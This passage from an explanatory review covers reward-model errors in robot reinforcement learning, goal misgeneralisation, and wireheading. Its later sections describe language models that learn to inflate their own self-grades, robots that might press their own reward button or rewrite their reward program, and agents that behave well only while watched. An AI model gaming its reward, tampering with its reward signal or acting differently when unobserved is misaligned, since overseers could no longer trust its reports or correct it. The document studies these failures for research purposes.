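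They then trained the policy further with reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. The reward for each attempt was the probability of success that a reward model, Robometer, estimated from eight images and the instruction. Other runs used a second reward model, RoboReward-8B. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, according to the simulator.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
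|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points, so the control runs show no clear change in wrong-object failures. These failures increased in all five Robometer runs. Because the policy, task and training method were the same, the increase must have come from the reward.

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have seen the robot improving. Robometer would also have passed the usual test of a reward model, which is whether it separates successes from failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the initial policy's attempts, the success has the higher score 85% of the time. But if the failure is one in which the robot opened the upper drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. In 352 of the 424 failures, the robot achieved very little,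 and Robometer scored those attempts low, which raised the overall figure and hid the problem.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by rescoring the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one (0.75 versus 0.60), which means it was effectively rewarding the arm for opening any drawer.

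The learned behaviour carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and the policies trained on true completion 10.0%. The gap between the last two is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

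### Which outcomes grow

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61. It might seem that training should then replace the failures with successes. To explain why both increased, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that maximises reward while penalising the policy for moving away from where it started. If all attempts with outcome *c* receive the same score *r*_*c*, the share of that outcome changes from *p*₀(*c*) to

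$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can optimize the score.

Suppose, using invented numbers similar to those on the drawer task, that 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve little. Their scores are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20, and β is 0.25. The three shares are multiplied by *e*^2.8, *e*^2.6 and *e*^0.8, or about 16.4, 13.5 and 2.2. Dividing each result by the total gives new shares of 45% for successes, 30% for wrong drawers and 25% for other failures. The wrong drawer's share more than doubles, even though it scores less than the right one, because most of the other attempts score far lower.

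With a large β, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all the attempts it is compared with. Here the overall average is 0.35, so both kinds of opened drawer become more common. The policy gradient update works similarly when its baseline is the average reward.

A small difference in scores can greatly change the effect of stronger training. The table also shows the case where the reward model gives 0.65 to successes and 0.70 to the wrong drawer.

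| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Success scores higher, β = 0.25 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Success scores higher, β = 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Wrong drawer scores higher, β = 0.25 | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| Wrong drawer scores higher, β = 0.02 | 9% | 91% | 0% |

Moderate training with either reward model at least roughly doubles the success rate, but also increases the number of wrong drawers. The model that ranks the outcomes in the wrong order can be identified only after much stronger training. Luo and colleagues saw a result similar to the last row in a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steered the policy's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong drawers rose from 8 to 54.

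Scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the initial policy's 512 recorded attempts separately. For Robometer, the predicted increases were 9.7 points for success and 7.2 points for wrong-object failures. The measured increases across eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-object failures may have been too low because training can produce new behaviour, while reweighting only changes how common existing behaviour is.

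### A prediction about cubes

The rule depends on what an outcome competes with, as a second task shows. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a decoy cube of almost the same red sat next to the target cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so whenever it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

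Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that Robometer would teach the arm to stack the decoy if the decoy was in the second position. With the decoy there, the share of attempts that ended with it on the block rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the cubes, the share fell from 18% to zero, as they had also predicted. With a reward for actually stacking the target, the share fell to zero in both arrangements.

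In a third arrangement, the decoy stayed in the second position but was blue in some attempts and near-red in others. Robometer gave the blue cube much lower scores, and the policy chose one position regardless of the decoy's colour. The arm learned to take the cube from the first position and stopped stacking decoys of either colour. The blue decoy's low scores therefore kept the robot from stacking the near-red decoy, even though Robometer still scored that one wrongly.

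The rule was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fully retrained the policy, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. Applying it takes one round of 120 to 512 attempts, which someone has to label, compared with 5,040 attempts for a training run. But an engineer has to understand the policy to apply the rule correctly. When the cubes were swapped, stacks of the decoy scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the version of the rule that worked for the drawers would have predicted more decoy stacks. The correct prediction required knowing that the arm chose by position, so the decoy competed only with the target.

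### Putting the other objects back

Keeping the policy closer to its starting point doesn't solve the problem, since wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from it. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to Robometer. After each attempt, they returned the simulator to each of the eight moments those images would show, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and rendered the images again. If the arm had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images showed that drawer in its original position. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

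Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on true completion. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. On the cube task, success rose from 19% to 82% and the arm never stacked the decoy. The real robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. When Luo and colleagues rendered the images again without moving anything back, the failures returned.

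They also tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm. This reduced the policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. Of the 88 original successes, 85 had nudged another drawer, so nearly all of them would have earned no reward under the rule.

The repair needs a simulator that can move objects back and a way to identify which objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects: if the household robot knocks over a vase on its way to the right drawer, the new images show the vase standing, and the robot gets its full reward. An owner who cares about the vase would have to score it separately. The evidence so far comes from two simulated tasks, with between one and eight training runs for each reward, and only the drawer task has been tried on a real robot.

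### False positives and paraphrases

Other work found different errors in vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can serve as reward models without any robot training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked such a model whether a simulated arm had completed an assembly task, and used its answers as the only reward. The model often reported success when the arm had only picked up the part. Over five training runs, the reward went up, but the arm never completed the task.

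A false success is usually worse for training than a missed one, because it gives the agent something other than the task to learn, while a missed success slows learning. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore looked for a better wording of the instruction before training. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips, most of which ended before the task was complete, and had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly. They scored each wording by the fraction of unfinished clips correctly rejected plus 0.01 times the fraction of successes recognised.

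With this formula, a wording that makes the model answer "no" every time scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, although a robot could learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search several times from different starting points to avoid settling on such a wording. They report that the chosen wordings improved learning in simulation and worked on a real arm putting a lid on a pot. But all the failed clips came from demonstrations of the right task. Because none showed a robot competently opening the wrong drawer, the search did not favor wordings that would catch that mistake.

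The wording of an instruction can change the reward even when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of the robots' instructions. In one example, a model gave the same recording 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

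When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of recordings both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5). GPT-5.1 did so for 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16%. RoboReward-8B, which had trained on scored robot recordings, did so for 11%. Larger models were not more consistent than smaller ones in the same family.

When 11 models each had to pick the best of 20 recordings, those that contradicted themselves more also tended to pick worse ones, with a correlation of 0.88. Jeung and colleagues didn't train any robots on the scores. A robot trained with one fixed wording would never encounter a contradiction, but what it learned might depend on which wording its owner chose.

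Averaging the scores over several paraphrases made the models more consistent, but it required extra queries and some contradictions remained. Training a small model on scored recordings, with a penalty for giving different scores to paraphrases, reduced its contradiction rate from 20% to 6%. Part of this improvement may have come from the recordings rather than the penalty, since a RoboReward model of similar size had a rate of 9%.

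Consistency also doesn't make a reward model accurate, because the model can give the same wrong score for every wording. RoboReward-8B was one of the most consistent models in this test, but it was one of the two whose rewards trained Luo and colleagues' arm to open the wrong drawer.

### When is an unforeseen method harmless?

An agent can earn its reward in an unexpected way without exploiting a flaw. Designers often use reinforcement learning because they want the agent to find better methods than they could show it. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) applies it to robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After training on a single demonstration per task, one such policy succeeded in about 17% of attempts at a set of long tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 92%.

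In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed an arm grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to push the can into place, which the researchers named "pushcut". The reward depended only on where the can ended up, so pushing received the same reward as lifting.

The flipped Lego block and the pushed can were both surprises, but the can reached the pot, while the block never ended up on top of the other one. If the owner cares only about where the can ends up, pushing is another way to do the job. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum from the Lego block to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

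Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning example to suggest that a proxy reward can usually leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one thing it includes. A faint scratch on the worktop probably matters less than getting the can to the pot, but a spill may matter just as much or more. A reward that checks only the can's position gives the same score to a sealed can and to an open one that has lost half its soup on the way.

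A method that does no harm in training may also matter later. A robot that has learned to push cans across a worktop may fail when the pot is on a shelf, where a robot that still lifts them could succeed. Both earn full reward on the worktop, so the owner would discover the difference only by testing them with the pot on a shelf.

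## How can a correct reward teach the wrong goal?

The robots that push cans and those that lift them differ only in method, but agents that earn the same reward in training can also differ in their goals. Even a correct reward can teach an agent the wrong goal, as when the household robot brought back a red sock instead of the blue ball.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of it in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. By the paper's definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

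A robot that spins on the spot when it sees a blue ball has lost its competence, which is a different problem. A robot that hides toys under the sofa has a flawed reward, which we can tell because its reward stays high while it does the wrong thing. The robot with the sock, by contrast, would get no reward if its owner were still holding the remote.

### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that pursued the wrong goal after some changes to its surroundings and lost competence after others. The agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. It got a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow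 the partner.

The researchers then swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Unlike most policies, this one received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. In training, following the partner had always led to the right spheres, although following itself was never rewarded.

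When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It lost little reward by getting stuck, since an agent that does nothing usually ends with a reward of about 0.

Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally consider an agent capable if a little further training would be enough for it to achieve that goal. If the household robot's camera could not detect blue objects at all, its failure to fetch the blue ball would count as a lack of competence.

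### Why the reward can't choose

If the ball is always the only red thing in the room, "fetch the ball" and "fetch the red thing" earn the same reward in every session. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation, pursuing the second does very badly by the standard of the first. If we know only that training produces a capable agent that does as well as possible in training, the agent may have the second goal.

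The proof shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive biases, the factors that make it more likely to learn one rule than another when both fit its experience equally well.

A small example shows how such a bias can work. Suppose the robot scores each object by how red and how round it looks:

$$s = w_{\text{red}}\,x_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{round}}\,x_{\text{round}}$$

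It picks the object up with probability σ(*s*), and both weights start at 0. After each pick-up with reward *R*, the policy gradient update (with no baseline) raises each weight in proportion to its input:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,R\,\big(1 - \sigma(s)\big)\,x_i$$

The ball looks fully red, so its redness is 1, but the blurry camera measures its roundness as only 0.5. The weight on redness therefore grows twice as fast as the weight on roundness. Once the weights reach 2.4 for redness and 1.2 for roundness, the ball scores 3 and the robot picks it up 95% of the time.

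Now the owner puts out a blue ball and a red sock. The ball scores 0.6 and the sock scores 2.4, so if the robot takes one of them, it takes the sock 86% of the time. The robot was never rewarded more for redness than for roundness, and its preference for red comes entirely from its blurry camera. With a sharp camera, the two weights would have been equal and the robot would have taken each object half the time.

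Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or when the agent can achieve it more often. They also point out that varied training can contribute to the problem, because an agent has to learn general skills before it can use them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent trained on a few fixed levels tends to memorise movements and fails completely elsewhere.

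### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues tested this with Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. They typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agent saw only the pixels on the screen.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it was not completely indifferent to it.

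The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped further. The great variety of obstacles and layouts had taught all the agents only how to get around. They also needed variety in the coin's position to learn to look for the coin.

In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. Even when the researchers made location an imperfect proxy by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on it until the region was quite large.

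In a second version of the maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere in the maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

In the last game, the agent collected keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in a corner of the screen.

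The keys resemble conditioned reinforcers, since a key usually came shortly before a reward. But these agents had stopped learning, so they could not learn to value surplus keys less.

### Simple rules and lucky seeds

Later experiments support the idea that agents learn simple rules first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, even though most episodes gave it evidence against that rule. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have behaved much like Langosco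 and colleagues' maze agent.

The agent's apparent preference for the yellow gem over the red line may have arisen partly because it often couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the game's images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the levels it sees. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference.

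When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, and the agent receives the two as separate grids of numbers, so it can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. According to the researchers, agents that rely on the red grid prefer the yellow gem because a green line doesn't show up there. Agents that rely on the green grid can see both objects, so shape can affect their choice.

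The researchers tested this explanation by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The agents' preferences between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves room for other causes.

In a further test of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who tested only a hundred agents would probably have missed this possibility.

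### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent had an actor, which was its policy, and a critic, which was a value function that helped train the actor. They shared a network for processing images, so we might expect them to have learned the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had been pursuing the spot the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped there or come back, but it kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there.

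The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to being next to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. These two rules never conflicted in training, because the episode ended when the agent reached the coin. After training, an actor like this one chooses its actions without using the critic, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would misjudge what the agent would do. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could learn a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

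### Training on the worst regret

Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because the researchers already knew that its position mattered. A designer usually doesn't know in advance which proxy an agent will learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a way to automatically find levels where pursuing the proxy leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal.

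Suppose the household robot's ball is red in 99 of 100 training sessions. In the other session the ball is blue, and there is a red sock on the floor. A fetched ball earns 1. Regret is the difference between the best return possible in a session and the return the robot gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for a particular session or game level, and *V*(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in it.

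| Robot | Return with a red ball | Return with a blue ball | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetches the ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetches whatever is red | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Fetches the ball but drops it 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

By average return, the clumsy robot is the worst of the three. By worst regret, it is much better than the robot that fetches red things. Ordinary training aims for a high average, while minimax regret training aims to make the worst regret as small as possible:

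$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about these aims. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume that it stops within some tolerance, ε, of the best possible score. In the first theorem, that score is an average over the training levels. If levels in which the two goals differ make up no more than ε of training, then some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere scores within ε of the best. In the example, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to accept the robot that fetches red things. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but not that training will find it, because it doesn't model the learner's biases.

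The second theorem limits how much reward a policy can lose. If the policy can observe which level it is in, it could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of these levels it meets later, even if the ball is blue every day.

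The guarantee requires that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level, though a weaker version holds when it can't. The designer must be able to train the agent in levels where the goals differ, and the search for the worst regret must cover those levels. For example, if every ball in the simulator is red, the search can't find a level with a blue one. The search must also find the worst level or come close, since the guarantee weakens as the search gets worse.

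Finally, the reward must be correct in those unusual levels. The reward models in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments would fail this condition because they gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so regret computed from those scores would not reliably expose the mistake.

### How well the search works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in three grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and they tested whether the mouse would go for the cheese or the dish when the two were apart. The third had keys and chests. The share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at 0% and 100%.

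Under ordinary training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents in the corner and key games pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The researchers also tested two methods that store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One of these, ACCEL, also makes slightly altered copies of the stored levels. In the corner game, both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals.

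ACCEL worked best when a program calculated the exact regret. In that case, it prevented misgeneralisation in all three games at every share above zero. But this calculation requires solving each level first. For keys and chests, the program checked 21,600 orders of collection per level, and nobody could do the equivalent for a household robot in an ordinary home.

Without such a program, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return in a level with the highest return it had ever achieved there. This estimate can miss levels where the agent could do much better. For example, if an agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests, its estimated regret is zero when it opens one again. In the key game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

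The methods also failed when revealing levels were very rare, because they had few or none to store and copy. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but could not take the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers let it move the cheese freely, it succeeded even if no level in the original mixture separated the goals. A designer who allows such changes has already recognised that the position of the cheese might matter, but may not know how the agent will respond to it. Even agents that did well overall sometimes had particular positions where they failed to get the cheese.

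Two simpler remedies worked less well. In the dish game, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps prevented less misgeneralisation than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. Training on the levels with the lowest return, instead of those with the highest regret, failed because it favoured mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. An agent can't learn anything from such mazes, but they made up about 80% of the stored levels in most runs of the corner game. A search for high regret leaves them out because their regret is zero, since no policy could do better.

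The dish game also shows how much the learner's biases matter. In the main experiments, the researchers made the dish easier to learn about by showing its position in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese's in only one. When they gave the dish a single layer, even ordinary training with few revealing levels became fairly resistant to misgeneralisation.

### Is this just a failure to generalise?

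Neural networks often rely on features that happen to match the right answer in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention an image classifier that labelled skin lesions as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Few people would say that this classifier had the goal of finding rulers. A sceptic could argue that an agent that runs past a coin has likewise learned an unreliable feature, and that talk of a wrong goal adds nothing. A "preference for yellow" can depend on which grid of numbers a network happens to use, which gives this objection some support.

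Shah and colleagues accept part of it, since they describe goal misgeneralisation as a subset of failures to generalise. They single it out because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent with the flipped view did little harm, while the agent that followed the wrong guide did worse than chance. Better navigation would help the first agent but make the second collect its penalties faster. The remedies also differ. In CoinRun, practice with more kinds of obstacles doesn't teach an agent to look for the coin.

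Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a loss of competence. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some location and if it were reacting to its surroundings by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only 7% for an agent that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths to illustrate the two failures instead of recording them from trained agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

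The boundary between goals and capabilities isn't always clear, either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that propose their own targets, calls the distinction a sensible way to describe behaviour. It also points out that judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent can reach it, which is a capability. An agent may therefore choose the wrong target because it misjudges what it can do.

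Looking inside one of the networks gives better evidence than behaviour alone. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was nearby, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes what it learned.

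Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. By changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, they could often send the agent to a location they chose, though not to every location.

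This agent's network represented where the cheese was and could steer the agent there, but did so only under some conditions. So when the agent ran to the corner, it had not simply failed to recognise the cheese. This behaviour is hard to describe as just a loss of competence, but it also counts against the idea that training had replaced one goal with another.

It is less clear how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary training. Designers also can't use the concept to determine which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young approach that question by trying to predict an agent's preferences from its training history.

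## Does the agent come to want the reward itself?

Agents have learned to pursue corners, keys and yellow things because these tended to come with reward in training. The reward signal always comes with reward. If the household robot can learn to want red things because its ball was red, it might also learn to want the button on its owner's remote to be pressed. It could then tidy only when it expected a press, or take the remote and press the button itself.

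Taking the remote would be wireheading, or raising the reward signal by changing how it is produced. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces the word to experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains. Hiding toys under the sofa isn't wireheading, because the owner still decides when to press. Tidying only when a press seems likely is reward-seeking, or choosing actions based on beliefs about what earns reward. It requires no tampering, and a robot that does it may behave perfectly while its owner watches.

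### Why a robot might leave the button alone

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward above all else. In his example of someone eating pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the shop is nearby" and "the evening will be fun". Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to want pizza and company. But if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would strengthen that thought too, and the person could eventually seek reward for its own sake.

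By the same argument, reward strengthens the parts of the household robot's network that recognise toys and steer them towards the box. If the robot later works out that the button causes this strengthening, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed.

The softmax update shows how much this depends on what the robot has tried. Suppose it tidies on 99% of evenings, for a reward of 1, and plays with the remote on the other 1%, for a reward of 10. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, an evening of tidying lowers the probability of playing with the remote from 1% to 0.98%, while a single evening with the remote raises it to almost 100%. Until that evening, the large reward for pressing the button has no effect on the robot. Turner accepts that such an early accident could be a problem, and recommends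 keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return, which here is to press the button all evening. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so a sensible agent will leave many actions untried, including wireheading.

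Turner also argues that foresight can protect an agent's existing goals. A robot that already cares about tidy rooms could predict that pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less, so it would refuse to press it. He thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. In a comment on the essay, Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict the effects of its own training could also predict the reward, and would pursue it unless something else mattered more. But this objection assumes that predicted reward already guides the agent's choices, which is the point in dispute.

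### When the signal is within reach

Africa and Ting tested what happens when an agent can easily control its own reward. They used a policy gradient method, the kind of algorithm Turner's essay is about, to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did a task and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

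They first proved that giving itself full marks is the best policy for an agent in the first condition. Let *h* be the most that an honest attempt can earn on average. Full marks at every step earn 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). An honest attempt followed by full marks at every later step earns at most *h* + γ/(1 − γ), so full marks from the start are better by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(h + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - h$$

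For example, if honest work earns at most 0.8, inflating the grade is better by at least 0.2, no matter how much the agent discounts the future.

Training moved the models toward wireheading. When Llama graded its own summaries of news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model rewarded for accuracy. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 on average. When the grades had no effect on the reward, they still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and wirehead at the same time.

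This result is compatible with Turner's account of training. The models produced high grades and were rewarded, so the algorithm made high grades more common, as it would have with any other rewarded output. The models didn't need a concept of reward. So even if training doesn't make an agent want reward, the agent can still wirehead if it can easily stumble on a way to do so. The experiment covered only two small models and three simple tasks.

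### Robots that plan

An agent that plans can choose an action it has never tried. Suppose the household robot has 100 steps in a house with five untidy rooms. Tidying a room takes 20 steps and earns three presses, so tidying the whole house earns 15. The remote is 10 steps away, and the robot could press the button once in each of the remaining 90 steps, for 90 presses. If the robot compares predicted rewards, and its model of the house predicts that its own presses will count as reward, it will go straight to the remote.

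In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse when an agent has this kind of incentive. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no path leads from the agent's actions through an event to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause that event. A path doesn't prove that the agent has such a goal, because it shows only that an influence is possible.

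Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. If a program scores a household robot from camera images, the robot could rewrite the program, or it could hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described tampering with the input in 2011, using an imaginary device called a delusion box that lets an agent alter what it observes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the program using a grid that contains one diamond and three rocks. At each step, the agent earns 1 for every diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for every rock there, so it can earn at most 1 per step. If it reversed those signs in the program, it could earn 3 per step by moving all three rocks into the goal area.

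A robot whose owner always held the remote in training may not know whether its own button presses would count as reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this uncertainty can lead to tampering. When people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked sending the reward, and no observation can refute this. This is the same kind of ambiguity as whether the reward was for the ball or for the colour red, but designers can resolve that one by changing the ball's colour.

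Even a small suspicion can be enough to make a planner investigate. Let *p* be the probability the robot gives to the idea that its own presses count. If it walks to the remote and the first press works, it earns 90. If the press does nothing, it still has 89 steps, enough to tidy four rooms and earn 12. Investigating beats tidying all five rooms when

$$90p + 12(1-p) > 15$$

which holds for any *p* above about 4%. Making the robot short-sighted wouldn't necessarily help, because the remote is ten steps away and the first tidy room is twenty.

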